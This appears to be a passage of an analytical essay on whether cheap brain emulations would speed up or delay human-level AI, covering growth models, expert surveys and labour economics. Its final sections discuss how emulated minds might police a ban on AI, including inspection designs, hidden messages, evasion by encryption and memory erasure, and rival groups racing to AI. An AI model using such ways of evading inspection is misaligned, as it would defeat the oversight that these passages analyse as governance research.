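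Hanson replied that a farmer could have said the same about the industrial revolution. Obstacles probably did delay that transition, but people eventually overcame them. A city or country that could dominate the world by growing quickly would have a strong reason to repeal its zoning laws. Caplan answered that the faster people try to change an economy, the more obstacles they run into.

Caplan is right that monthly doubling needs much better evidence than a machine shop. The shop makes machines, but it doesn't make its own building, power supply or computer chips, each of which has its own supply chain. His claim that the economy could never double even in a year is harder to defend. In a comment under the first post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked him which part of the infrastructure no amount of new technology could double in a year, and Caplan's list of bottlenecks doesn't really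 answer that. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains that standard growth models also predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers well enough. More capital then produces more output, which pays for more capital, and a shortage of labour doesn't stop the cycle.

Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives a more detailed estimate of how quickly a robot economy could double. It assumes today's physical technology and an unlimited supply of AI to do the thinking, which is close to what cheap ems would provide. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its own buildings and equipment each year, so it could copy itself in about two years if it made nothing else. Better management might cut this time by a factor of two to four, but the difficulty of building complex factories quickly would lengthen it.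 Forethought settles on roughly a year for the first doubling, although an appendix ends with "a few years". Later doublings could be much faster. Rat populations can double in six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, which shows that complicated things can reproduce quickly, though not necessarily that factories can.

Some goods already grow at such rates. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at times, and Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*. But these goods can draw money, workers and materials from a much larger economy. Hanson himself pointed out in a 1998 paper that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them.

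A doubling time of about a year therefore seems a better guess than a month for a young em economy. The em era's ten doublings would then take ten years, twelve times as long as in Hanson's basic calculation, but AI would still arrive 140 years earlier than without ems.

Even if Caplan were largely right, ems would not necessarily delay AI. Suppose that zoning, mining and construction held the doubling time to five years, and that half of growth still came from making more ems. Those obstacles would slow down builders far more than programmers, so AI research would run ahead of the rest of the economy. If it went ten times as fast as other innovation, the product $g \times u$ would be 5, and ten doublings' worth of AI progress would take ten years:

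$$T = \frac{10 \times 5 \text{ years}}{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10} = 10 \text{ years}$$

Slower growth of the whole economy counts against Hanson's picture of vast em cities, but it has less effect on when AI arrives.

### Where the three centuries come from

The weakest input is $N$. Whenever Hanson met AI researchers with at least twenty years in the field, he asked what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent. At 5 to 10 per cent every twenty years, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

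AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers Hanson collected from about fifteen people between 2012 and 2017. They vary enormously. Thore Husfeldt put progress on explanations that humans can understand at less than 0.5 per cent, which implies more than 4,000 years to reach human level, while Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction, a kind of puzzle-solving, had passed human level twenty years earlier. Hanson says these researchers had noticed no acceleration, but of the nine who addressed this, four thought progress was speeding up, three thought it was steady and two thought it was slowing down.

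Alexander complained in his review that Hanson preferred these conversations to published surveys of hundreds of researchers, most of whom expected human-level AI within fifty years. He also thought Hanson held emulation forecasts to a much lower standard. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson hadn't asked a single neuroscientist when brain scanning would be ready, and had relied on a few articles by enthusiasts.

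It turns out that the choice of respondents matters a great deal. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance*, reported on a large survey of machine learning researchers, and some of them had answered a version of Hanson's question. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates from both sets of answers in the same way. Dividing the results by fifteen gives the number of doublings that Hanson's formula needs:

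| Whose answers | Median years to human-level AI, from 2020 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey (about 15 people) | 372 | 25 |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more in the subfield (8) | 142 | 9.5 |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more (38) | 86 | 5.7 |
| 2016 survey, everyone (107) | 36 | 2.4 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years (69) | 24 | 1.6 |

Hanson suggested that experience explains the difference between the surveys, and it clearly explains some of it. Researchers who started in the 1990s had lived through slow decades that their younger colleagues had missed. That could make the veterans better judges of the long-run pace, or they may have been averaging over a period that was no longer a good guide to the future. In the larger survey, 67 per cent thought that progress in their subfield was accelerating. Hanson had also asked about older subfields, such as analogical reasoning,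 that don't appear in a survey of machine learning.

Ten years later, it is fairly clear that the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues were closer on language than the experts Hanson asked. They expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026, and language models now do both well. In 2013 Claire Cardie told Hanson that natural language processing had come 20 per cent of the way to human level in twenty years, a rate that would get it there in 2093. In 2016 Henry Kautz said 10 per cent, which extrapolates to 2196, though he thought progress was speeding up. Robotics has stayed closer to what Hanson's respondents expected, but AGI in the sense used here needs only mental skills.

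AI has also begun to help with its own development, which makes three more centuries of progress at a constant pace unlikely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes systems that complete very large software projects when the results are easy to check, and predicts considerably faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. The forecast *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites an estimate that AI makes AI research labour as a whole 1.7 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported.

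This evidence not only lowers $N$ but also undermines Hanson's assumption that AI and the economy advance more or less together, which no longer holds. At fifteen years per doubling, the world economy went through about two thirds of a doubling between 2016 and 2026. If AI needed twenty doublings, it should have made about 3 per cent of the necessary progress. It made far more, because companies put large amounts of money and chips into AI while the rest of the economy grew at its usual pace. The relative speed of AI research, $u$, therefore rose sharply without any ems.

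*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI* notes that, as of 2024, Hanson still expected ems to come first.

### If only a few years of AI work remain

Putting smaller numbers into the formula gives very short em eras:

| AI work remaining at today's pace | Doublings | With monthly doublings | With yearly doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 years | 10 | 10 months | 10 years |
| 36 years | 2.4 | 10 weeks | 2.4 years |
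| 5 years | 0.33 | 10 days | 4 months |
| 3 years | 0.2 | 6 days | 10 weeks |

The bottom rows shouldn't be taken literally, because they are calculated as if the economy already doubled every month or year on the day the first cheap ems appear. No economy could change that quickly. Hanson himself allows five to ten years for the transition to monthly doublings. If AI would arrive in three years anyway, it would arrive near the beginning or middle of that transition, before there was much of an em economy.

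Copying an em takes almost no time, but each copy needs a computer. The AI chips expected at the end of 2027 could run 5,000 ems, on the generous assumption that every chip could switch to that work. Starting from there, if the supply of chips kept doubling every seven months, it could run about 16,000 ems after one year and 180,000 after three. These numbers are probably too high, because memory has been improving more slowly. Reaching them would also require AI companies to shut down all their own systems. If the companies gave up only 1 per cent of their chips, the world would have about 1,800 ems after three years.

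Those ems might be excellent researchers, but if they sped up AI research by a tenth, they would shorten the three-year wait for AI by only about three months. The em era would be short mainly because AI was already close.

The comparison with a world without ems also changes. Hanson assumes that this world would go on doubling its output every fifteen years, but AI that was nearly able to do all mental work would speed up growth by itself. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who expect AGI later than most people in the AI industry, still think that AI will make the economy double every year or two, according to the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025). If $b$ is the doubling time without ems, the threshold for a delay becomes

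$$g \times u < \frac{d}{b}$$

With $b$ at two years and $d$ at one year, ems would delay AI if the product fell below a half, which is its value in Hanson's example where half of growth comes from making more ems. But AI workers can be copied too, so growth without ems would also owe less to innovation, and the product would have to fall further before ems delayed AI. Still, once AI has sped up the economy, ems no longer have a factor of 180 in their favour, and fairly small changes in what they work on could determine whether they speed up or delay AI.

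### What it would mean if ems came first

Hanson's estimate of three centuries may be reasonable for worlds where ems arrive before AI, but it is a poor forecast overall. If AI is easy to build, engineers will almost certainly finish it before anyone can emulate a human brain. Ems have a good chance of coming first only if AI is hard to build, so their arriving first would be evidence that it is.

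Bayes' rule shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose that today you give a 20 per cent chance that AI is "hard", meaning that it needs many more decades of work, and an 80 per cent chance that it is "easy". Suppose also that ems would come first in 60 per cent of hard worlds and 2 per cent of easy ones. These numbers are only an illustration. If ems then do come first, the probability that AI is hard becomes

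$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.12}{0.136} \approx 88\%$$

Someone who began with only a 5 per cent chance that AI is hard would end up at 61 per cent. The result is more sensitive to how often ems would arrive first if AI is easy. If that happened 10 per cent of the time instead of 2, the 88 per cent would drop to 60.

There are good reasons to keep this number low. Alexander pointed out that engineers have usually built a machine before they understood the living thing that does the same job. They made cars without imitating muscle, and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane didn't flap its wings. The possibility of brain-like AI lowers the number further, because the neuroscience needed for an em would probably be enough to build brain-like AI first. If ems still came first, AI would have been too hard to build even after decades of ordinary engineering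 and a great deal of help from neuroscience.

This would make the history of an em era very easy to misread. Suppose that AI would take another 100 years in a hard world and 5 in an easy one. Before anyone knows which technology will come first, the expected wait is

$$0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 5 = 24 \text{ years}$$

If ems come first, the same calculation with 88 and 12 per cent gives about 89 years. The expected wait almost quadruples before the ems have done anything. Someone who compared worlds where ems came first with worlds where they didn't would find that AI took much longer to arrive after ems, and might conclude that ems had delayed it.

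People living at the time would have better evidence than the order of events, because they could see how capable AI was, how fast it was improving and why it had stalled. If governments had banned advanced AI, for example, ems might come first even though AI was technically easy. The wait for AI would then depend on how long the ban lasted, and counting doublings would do little to predict it.

If the first cheap ems appeared in 2060 and AI followed in 2075, AI would arrive decades later than most 2026 forecasts, which put AGI before or around 2050. Ems would have been running much of the economy for fifteen years of that delay. But if AI would have taken until 2160 without ems, they would have brought it forward by 85 years.

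## Would cheap emulated workers weaken the motive to build AI?

Cheap ems would probably make AI a less attractive investment compared with other research, so an em economy might double more times before AI arrived. But they are unlikely to delay AI in calendar time, because ems would have to neglect AI almost completely, and several reasons for building it would remain even if cheap ems filled every job.

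### What AI would save

Suppose a human worker costs $50 an hour and a company develops AI that does the same work for $0.50. Each hour of work the AI takes over saves $49.50. Now suppose ems already do this work for $1 an hour. The AI then saves only $0.50, so the reward per hour is lower by a factor of 99.

This argument is easy to overstate because it is based on only one hour of work. If the em economy uses a thousand hours of such work for every hour that people used to do, the AI saves $500 instead of $49.50. The two savings are equal at 99 hours.

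The extra hours have to come from economic growth. A low price isn't enough by itself, because a company with the same AI in a world without ems could also charge $1 an hour and win the same new customers. It could earn at least as much as it would in an em economy of the same size. But an em economy would soon be much larger. Growing 99-fold takes about seven doublings, or seven months if output doubles monthly and seven years if it doubles yearly.

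A larger economy also has more money for every other kind of research. Whether AI attracts investment ahead of batteries or medicine therefore depends less on the dollars it saves than on the proportion:

| Cost of AI per hour | Saved by replacing a human at $50 | Saved by replacing an em at $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 80% | Nothing |
| $1 | 98% | Nothing |
| $0.50 | 99% | 50% |
| $0.05 | 99.9% | 95% |

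Very cheap AI would be almost as valuable with ems as without them, but ems would hurt AI that is still expensive. Without ems, a company could sell AI that costs $10 an hour to run and spend the profits on a better version. In an em economy, nobody would buy that AI, so investors would have to pay for every improvement until AI became cheaper than ems.

### Work that ems would take back

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that ems would even win back work that software had already taken from people. He starts by arguing that an old technology lasts longer when the new one's average advantage is small compared with how much that advantage varies from one use to another. Asphalt roads carry far more traffic than gravel ones, and air conditioning has displaced fans and thick walls in most buildings in rich, hot places. But people still walk although they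 have cars, and build with wood although they have steel.

Mental tasks and the programs that do them vary widely, so Hanson would normally expect people to lose their jobs to software gradually. But computer hardware keeps improving and human brains don't, which handicaps human workers at every task and could make them lose nearly all their jobs in a short time. Ems would run on the same hardware as AI, so they wouldn't have this handicap. Hanson therefore expects a "big reversion" when cheap ems arrive, after which they would stay competitive in many jobs for a long time.

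He gives no numbers, but a simple model illustrates his reasoning. Suppose that AI is on average $10^m$ times cheaper than the worker it competes with, and that its advantage varies across tasks in a bell curve (on a logarithmic scale) with standard deviation $s$. The worker is still cheaper on a share of tasks equal to

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point. If $s$ is 1, for example, AI's advantage on a typical task is up to ten times larger or smaller than its average.

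| AI's average cost advantage | Threefold variation (s = 0.5) | Tenfold (s = 1) | Hundredfold (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times cheaper than humans, before ems | Humans keep 0.03% | 4% | 20% |
| None, once ems cost a fiftieth as much as humans | Ems do 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times cheaper than ems | Ems keep 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 100 times cheaper than ems | Less than 0.01% | 2% | 16% |

Ems win back a great deal of work in every column, but they keep it for long only if AI's advantage varies a lot.

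Hanson has another reason to expect them to keep it. He thinks the brain's software is highly integrated and abstract, whereas engineers build programs from separate modules. Modular programs are smaller and quicker to write but become obsolete sooner. Matching the brain at what it does best would therefore take unrealistically large investments for a long time to come.

His argument assumes that no research team will discover one or a few insights that suddenly let a machine do almost all mental work better than anyone else. He calls that scenario "pretty crazy", though not impossible, because computer science has advanced about as gradually as most other fields. If he is wrong, AI could gain a large advantage on nearly every task at once, and he accepts that ems could then lose most of their jobs quickly. The motive for building AI would also be different, because a team that thought such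 an insight was within reach wouldn't care much about the hourly price of em labour.

Language models support part of Hanson's view, since several companies sell models of similar ability and no single team has left all the others behind. But the same model can translate a contract, write software and tutor a student, and a better version usually improves at all three. AI's advantage therefore seems to vary less from task to task than Hanson expected when he compared separate programs, which makes ems less likely to stay competitive for long.

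Hanson is now much more confident that an em era will happen. In his book he gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his analysis would be a useful guide to the future, and in the post he raised this to 80 per cent. He adds that his scenario would still be relevant if ems earned only 10 per cent of world income. In that case AI companies would still have plenty of customers, so the effect on AI's timing would be very different than if ems did nearly everything.

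### Competition for chips

Ems and AI would need the same chips. Hanson expects competition to push most em wages down to no more than about four times the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. If wages were four times that cost, 25 cents of each $1 would cover running costs, so replacing an em with an unpaid AI that needed as much hardware would save at most 75 cents.

But by Carlsmith's estimate, AI might need only one chip to do the work of an em that needs 20,000. Even if better software made ems a hundred times more efficient, AI could do the same job with half a per cent of the chips. Employers would want such AI even if it were no smarter than a person. So the claim that human-level AI would save them little holds only if AI needs nearly as many chips as an em.

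Developers would have to rent chips before they had any such AI to sell, and in an em economy those chips could be running workers instead. This competition for chips matters less if each em needs a lot of hardware. At 20,000 chips per em, a three-month training run on a million chips would displace only 50 ems. If hardware had become so cheap that those ems cost $1 an hour each, the whole run would cost about $110,000, compared with $4.4 billion at $2 per chip per hour. The low price wouldn't be due to ems, since the cheap hardware would have existed anyway, but AI research would be so inexpensive that even a weak motive might be enough.

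Ems could also become cheap if someone found a way to run each one on a single chip. A training run that used a million chips would then displace a million em workers, and AI developers would have to outbid those workers' employers for the chips.

### Cheap labour and farm machines

Economists have long disagreed about whether cheap labour discourages invention. John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when something needed for production becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) gives historical examples. Britain adopted the spinning jenny much faster than France and India, where wages were lower. In 14th-century China, people spun hemp on a sophisticated wheel that later fell out of use, which one historian attributes to cheap labour.

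Scarce labour can also discourage invention, because a new machine has fewer workers to use it and firms earn less. Most standard growth models predict this. Acemoglu found that the outcome depends on how technology affects the value of an additional worker. Write $Y$ for output, $L$ for labour and $\theta$ for the level of technology. A technology is "strongly labour-saving" if

$$\frac{\partial^2 Y}{\partial L \, \partial \theta} < 0$$

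This means better technology makes an extra worker less valuable. The order of the two derivatives doesn't matter, so an extra worker also makes better technology less valuable, and firms with plenty of workers invest less in it. If the expression is positive, they invest more in it. Acemoglu notes that wages have risen with technology over the long run, which suggests most technology makes workers more valuable.

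Cheap ems would discourage developers from building AI that replaces ems, but they would add customers for AI that helps ems with tasks such as checking code. The first kind of AI is like a tomato harvester, which lets a farm grow the same crop with fewer workers, while the second is more like a new fertiliser, which lets the same workers grow more. Developers might therefore concentrate on AI tools, although improving those tools could still lead to AGI.

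Three studies of American farming tested what happens when cheap labour disappears. Hornbeck and Naidu (2014), in *When the Levee Breaks*, examined the Great Mississippi Flood of 1927. White planters had relied on low-paid Black workers and tried to keep them through restrictive laws, threats of violence and promises of protection. Many of these workers left after the flood. Hornbeck and Naidu compared flooded counties with others in the same state, using a sample of 163 counties. By 1930, the Black share of the population in a fully flooded county had fallen by 14 per cent relative to unflooded counties. By 1940, the value of its farm equipment had risen by about 80 per cent relative to unflooded counties, or 46 per cent after adjusting for geography. Counties near other large southern rivers showed no comparable change.

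The planters seem to have bought machines mainly because cheap labour was no longer available, since they had tried hard to keep their workers and land values didn't jump when they mechanised. The flood was probably too small to make anyone invent new machines, so it is evidence only about the adoption of existing ones.

The other two studies concern the Bracero programme, which supplied American farms with almost half a million seasonal workers from Mexico each year until the government ended it in 1964. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) compared states that had depended on these workers to different degrees. They calculated that wages in a heavily dependent state should have risen by about 12 per cent if farmers hadn't adapted, but they found no detectable rise. After the programme ended, Californian tomato growers quickly bought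 harvesting machines, which had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled each worker's output. Growers in Ohio, who had not lost workers, did not switch to the machines. Where no suitable machine existed, as with lettuce and asparagus, farmers mostly grew less.

In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, San (2023) tested for an effect on invention by counting harvesting patents that mentioned each of 16 crops. The crops' dependence on foreign seasonal labour ranged from 2 per cent for tobacco to 55 per cent for lettuce. After the programme ended, each additional percentage point of dependence went with 3.3 per cent more patents a year. The effect lasted at least 15 years and was stronger for technologies related to labour-intensive tasks. The numbers were small. Crops had averaged about four patents a year before the programme ended, and a crop whose dependence was one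 standard deviation higher gained roughly three more a year afterwards.

San applies his result to AI, suggesting that automation could slow itself down by releasing workers and so making labour cheaper. Extending the result to ems is a much bigger inference. In San's one-standard-deviation case, a crop loses about 16 per cent of its labour and gains 71 per cent more patents. If that relationship held at every scale, a thousand times as much labour would cut invention by a factor of a billion, which is absurd. The farm evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect but can't be used to estimate its size.

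Ems also differ from farm workers in ways that favour AI. Farm workers didn't design the harvesters that replaced them, but many ems would be engineers who could help build AI. San compared crops, so he measured which ones inventors focused on. Ems would make mental work cheap everywhere, so inventors would turn to whatever was still expensive, which would mostly be hardware and energy. That would give them a reason to build AI that could do an em's job on fewer chips.

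### Reasons to build AI anyway

Cheap ems would make AI cheaper to develop as well as less rewarding to sell. Suppose a $100 million project spends half its budget on researchers and half on chips. Replacing people at $50 an hour with equally good ems at $1 an hour would cut the cost to $51 million. That would roughly offset a halving of the reward, but not a 99-fold drop. A project that spent nearly all its money on chips would save very little.

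The researchers might also be better. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016), a reply to Hanson on a personal blog, cites an estimate that raising a country's average IQ by 40 points raises its productivity by 50 per cent. AI research presumably depends more on intelligence than driving a truck does, so the blogger thinks smarter ems could more than double the rate of AI progress. This is plausible, but employers would choose very clever ems for other research too, so AI would advance faster relative to trucking but not necessarily relative to medicine.

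An even better reason to build AI is that superhuman ability may have no substitute. A laboratory could hire a million excellent emulated physicists and still fail to find a theory that no human mind could grasp. A government that wanted weapons its rivals couldn't understand would have the same problem. Neither would judge AI by how much it saved on wages. Cheap ems compete mainly with AI at or below human level, so they may do less to weaken the motive to build superintelligence.

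On Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that such a prize would attract enormous investment, because he thinks formal research pays too little. But investors could still fund it if they overestimated the returns. AI companies have already committed huge sums to AI in the hope of unusually large rewards, and an em economy could contain investors with similar hopes.

Employers might also prefer workers with no claim to wages or rights. They would save little on wages. Hanson points out that ems' low pay would remove most of the profit from enslaving them, and the same reasoning applies to replacing them with unpaid AI. Employers may benefit more from not depending on ems. Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person, which would negotiate over labour as a group. A company that relied on copies of a single engineer could lose its entire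 workforce if her clan went on strike. It might therefore develop AI as insurance, even if the AI was slightly more expensive than the ems. It would have less reason to do so if AI gained rights of its own.

### How strong the brake could be

A weaker motive would slow AI mainly by reducing its share of all research effort. If progress varies with the square root of effort, halving AI's share would slow it to 71 per cent of its usual pace relative to other technology. In Hanson's example, where AI is still ten economic doublings away, the effect would be:

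| AI's share of research effort | Doublings until AI | With monthly doublings | With yearly doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 | 10 months | 10 years |
| Half | 14 | 14 months | 14 years |
| A tenth | 32 | 2.6 years | 32 years |
| A hundredth | 100 | 8 years | 100 years |

On these assumptions, ems would delay AI in calendar time only if they cut AI's share of research to 1/225 in an economy that doubled yearly, or to 1/32,400 in one that doubled monthly. If half of the economy's growth came from making more ems, a cut to 1/56 would be enough with yearly doubling. The figures for a cut to a hundredth are probably too low, because an economy is unlikely to double a hundred times at the same pace, and AI would take longer if growth slowed.

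A cut to between a half and a tenth seems plausible. AI that costs half as much as an em keeps about half of its proportional value, and developers would also lose the income from selling weaker systems. But demand for superhuman ability and the chance to save chips would probably prevent a much deeper cut. The em economy would then go through 1.4 to 3 times as many doublings before AI arrived, though better researchers could offset an increase at the low end of that range.

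If AI was already close and output would double every two years even without ems, then in an em economy that doubled yearly, cutting AI's share of research to a quarter would be enough to delay AI. But ems are least likely to be cheap in that case, and at $40,000 an hour, or even $75, they would take very little work away from AI.

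## Could emulated minds choose to hold AI back?

Emulated minds could hold AI back, but probably not for long unless one group, or a coalition able to police everyone else, controlled nearly all of the world's computing power. It seems more likely that a leading group of ems would delay building AI for a few months or years while it worked out how to do so safely. The world could then be much better prepared for superintelligence, even if superintelligence still arrived decades earlier than it would have without ems.

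### Why an em world might not last

Salamon called whole brain emulation "not a stable state", because emulated minds would build AGI unless they somehow reached a "stable cessation of research". She listed four conditions in which a society could remain permanently: totalitarianism, human extinction, a controlled intelligence explosion, and an uncontrolled one. Only the first two would permanently prevent AI, so a lasting halt isn't necessarily good.

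A halt would also have to survive on the ems' own clock. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down in each year that the ems experience. It would then last 100 subjective years on average, which is about five weeks at 1,000 times human speed. To have an even chance of lasting a century by the calendar, or 100,000 subjective years, its yearly chance of breaking down would have to be about seven in a million:

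$$\frac{\ln 2}{100{,}000} \approx 0.000007$$

This overstates some threats. A rival would still need years of calendar time to build a secret chip factory. But quarrels, changes of leadership and new ideas about how to build AI would all come at the speed of the ems.

### Four thousand years of preparation

In Salamon's example, a speed-up of 1,000 turns a four-year lead into 4,000 years of thinking, which requires much less than a permanent halt to AI. The thinking time is the lead multiplied by the speed-up, so Bostrom's similar example, with a six-month lead and a speed-up of 100,000, gives 50,000 years.

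| Lead over rivals | Speed of the ems | Subjective years available |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100,000 times human | 50,000 |
| 4 years | 1,000 times | 4,000 |
| 4 years | 5 times | 20 |
| 6 months | 5 times | 2.5 |

On present chips, the first ems could run at about five times human speed at most, so the early advantage would be closer to 20 years than to 4,000. The leading group could partly make up for this by running more copies. Fifty ems could do the work of about 1,000 human researchers, or 4,000 years of ordinary research over the four years. But no single mind would have thought about the problem for more than 20 years, which matters if each step depends on the one before. The ems would also cost about $70 billion at $40,000 an hour each, while 1,000 human researchers at $200 an hour would cost about $1.6 billion. A government that wanted more safety research at that stage should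 hire people instead.

Faster ems would give the group far more time to think, but they wouldn't necessarily make AI late by the calendar. Suppose that AI is 30 years away without ems and that fast ems could build it in two years if they hurried:

| What happens | Calendar years until AI | Subjective years of safety work first |
|---|---|---|
| There are no ems | 30 | None |
| The leading ems hurry | 2 | None |
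| They spend a four-year lead on safety, then build AI | 6 | 4,000 |
| They never build AI and stop everyone else | Never | No limit |

The ems in the third row wait, so AI arrives four years later than they could have built it, but still 24 years earlier than it would have without them. The delay amounts to thousands of years only in the ems' subjective time.

The ems may also have less time than their lead in emulation suggests, because a rival could build AI without emulation. If the lead is four years but the rival needs only three to build AI, the ems have at most three years unless they can stop the rival's project. That is 3,000 subjective years at a thousand times human speed, or 15 at five times.

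Salamon thought the time would be valuable because countries in an arms race are tempted to neglect safety for speed. People could also prepare for ems in advance, since ems would behave more or less like humans. Salamon proposed using what psychologists already know to choose candidates for emulation and to design institutions that give ems good incentives.

She saw another advantage in ems running on the same hardware as AI. She quoted a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months, because faster computers let less capable people build dangerous programs. Ems would speed up along with the computers, so the computers would not seem to them to get any faster, and they would find it easier to keep track of the AI programs they were testing. This works only if ems use better chips to think faster. If they used the chips to run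 more copies at the same speed, the AI programs would speed up relative to them.

### How copies could police a ban

A group that wants to stop everyone else from building AI must first be able to trust its own members. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies of one person could trust each other unusually well. Testers would observe a saved em in staged situations and inspect its software until they were sure of its loyalties, and the group would then run as many copies as it needed. Because experience might change a copy's values, each one would run only briefly, like Hanson's spurs, and consent to deletion. A "superorganism" is a group of ems willing to sacrifice themselves in this way for shared aims.

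With enough hardware, a superorganism could assign one loyal inspector to each of a country's other residents. Shulman thought such inspectors could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, and they could presumably enforce a ban on AI too. He noted that they could also defend a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could set up joint inspections. Each side would contribute copies to every inspection team, and the team would run inside a program whose code both sides could read. Any inspector could raise the alarm alone. Messages out of the team would be short and public, which would make it hard to hide other information in them. The team would also be regularly reset to a saved state, so a country could let inspectors see its secrets knowing they would soon forget them. This would ease the fear that inspectors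 will spy, which Bostrom names as one of the main drawbacks of arms treaties today.

But an inspector who starts afresh every few hours can't notice that a laboratory has been buying a few extra chips every month. The team would need to keep external records, which can leak.

Bostrom also warns that digital minds could design a new AI without leaving much physical evidence, and that encryption could hide their work from investigators. Even reliable lie detectors might not help, because an official could order her staff to break a treaty and then erase her own memory of the order.

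Limits on AI would probably be easiest to police at the start of an em era, when both ems and advanced AI need large datacentres that inspectors can find and count. Policing would become harder if AI improved enough to need only a few chips.

Speed would help inspectors too. Salamon suggested that many copies of fast ems could monitor later, less human kinds of AI. At 1,000 times human speed, an inspector would experience a three-month training run as 250 years. At five times human speed, the run would seem to last 15 months. That is still a useful gain, but today's language models already write faster than a person can read, so an inspector at that speed might only just keep up with one of them.

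Hanson was unconvinced by the idea of superorganisms. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observed that evolution and human organisations both produce closely shared values within a brain or a team, but much less so across a whole species or nation. He added that people who want the same thing can still work badly together. A group that keeps returning its members to one saved file also loses much of what they learned in different jobs, because there may be no easy way to merge several minds into one. Hanson expects copies trained for the same work to coordinate a bit better than other workers, but sees no reason why this would extend to a whole civilisation.

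His objection is more convincing for an economy than for a police force. Inspectors don't have to invent much, so a superorganism could accept some loss of innovation in that one role. Inspectors would still have to keep up with AI developers who were free to learn and specialise, so they would need regular retraining and fresh loyalty tests.

### Would ems want to wait?

Most ems would have a personal reason to oppose AI that could outdo them. A human who loses her job to AI might live on savings or government support, but an em who can no longer earn enough to pay for its hardware might stop running. Em workers could therefore favour a ban even if their employers wanted AI.

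Salamon thought ems might also take a longer view than people do now. They could live indefinitely, which might make them less willing to gamble, and they would already have lived through one radical change in technology. Bostrom notes that people might want superintelligence soon because almost everyone alive today will die within a century, and superintelligence might be able to save them. An em that can store a backup has much less need to hurry. Biological humans would still have that reason to hurry, and they might own many of the chips.

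Shulman's proposal weakens the survival motive for ems to hold AI back. He wants inspectors who don't mind being deleted, and such ems have little personal reason to fear being replaced by AI. They would hold AI back only if their superorganism's shared aims required it. A superorganism that expected to own the AI might decide that its aims required building it.

### The reward for breaking an agreement

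Even if most ems wanted to wait, a ban would be fragile with many independent groups. Suppose that each group keeps to the ban with 99.9 per cent probability during one doubling of the economy, and that a single defector is enough to end it:

| Independent groups | Chance the ban survives one doubling | Chance it survives ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |

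Hanson expects about a thousand clans to earn most of the wages in an em economy. For a ban among that many clans to have an even chance of lasting ten doublings, each clan would need a 99.993 per cent chance of keeping to it during each doubling.

The table treats the groups as independent and assumes that every attempt succeeds. Inspections would improve the odds, but they would have to be extremely good, because the prize is so large. Let $G$ be what a group gains if it secretly builds AI, $L$ what it loses if inspectors stop it, and $q$ the chance that they do. Cheating doesn't pay on average only if

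$$q > \frac{G}{G + L}$$

If the gain is 100 times the loss, inspectors have to catch more than 99 per cent of cheats in time.

Bostrom gives a reason to think the gain could be that large. Once ems do the research, AI might go from plan to finished system within days, so a group only a few days ahead could dominate the rest. Three days at 1,000 times human speed is about eight subjective years. But if spying and leaks speed up as much as research does, rivals will catch up as quickly as they do now, relative to the pace of research, and a short lead won't give much advantage.

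Competition could undermine a ban even if nobody set out to build AI. Shulman expects wages in an unregulated market to barely cover the cost of hardware. A group that edited its ems to be slightly more productive could then expand enormously, while a group that refused might be unable to pay its costs. Groups would be under great pressure to accept edits that carried some risk of insanity or changed values. Salamon warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. A ban on de novo AI would therefore also have to restrict editing, or a non-human superintelligence could arise from the ems themselves.

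Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines a power that could destroy its enemy in a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but ems used to deletion would treat the losses as routine, provided that the survivors could build new hardware and copy themselves again. A powerful superorganism might threaten such an attack to impose a ban on AI, but its rivals would have good reason to race to develop AI before it could do so.

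### Stolen ems and stolen computers

An AI developer who didn't want to ask permission could steal emulated workers. One copied file might provide an excellent researcher, and with enough hardware the thief could run a thousand copies of her. Shulman thinks the temptation to pirate emulated minds would be greater than for any software today, because labour would make up a much larger share of business costs.

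The thief would also need computers to run them on. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger seems to depend heavily on whether people can protect their computing power. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, but is more likely to destabilise world politics if processor time is easy to steal. Publishing research methods openly seems to make emulation safer if the computers can be secured, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour open science and free software because they find some reasons to think security is achievable.

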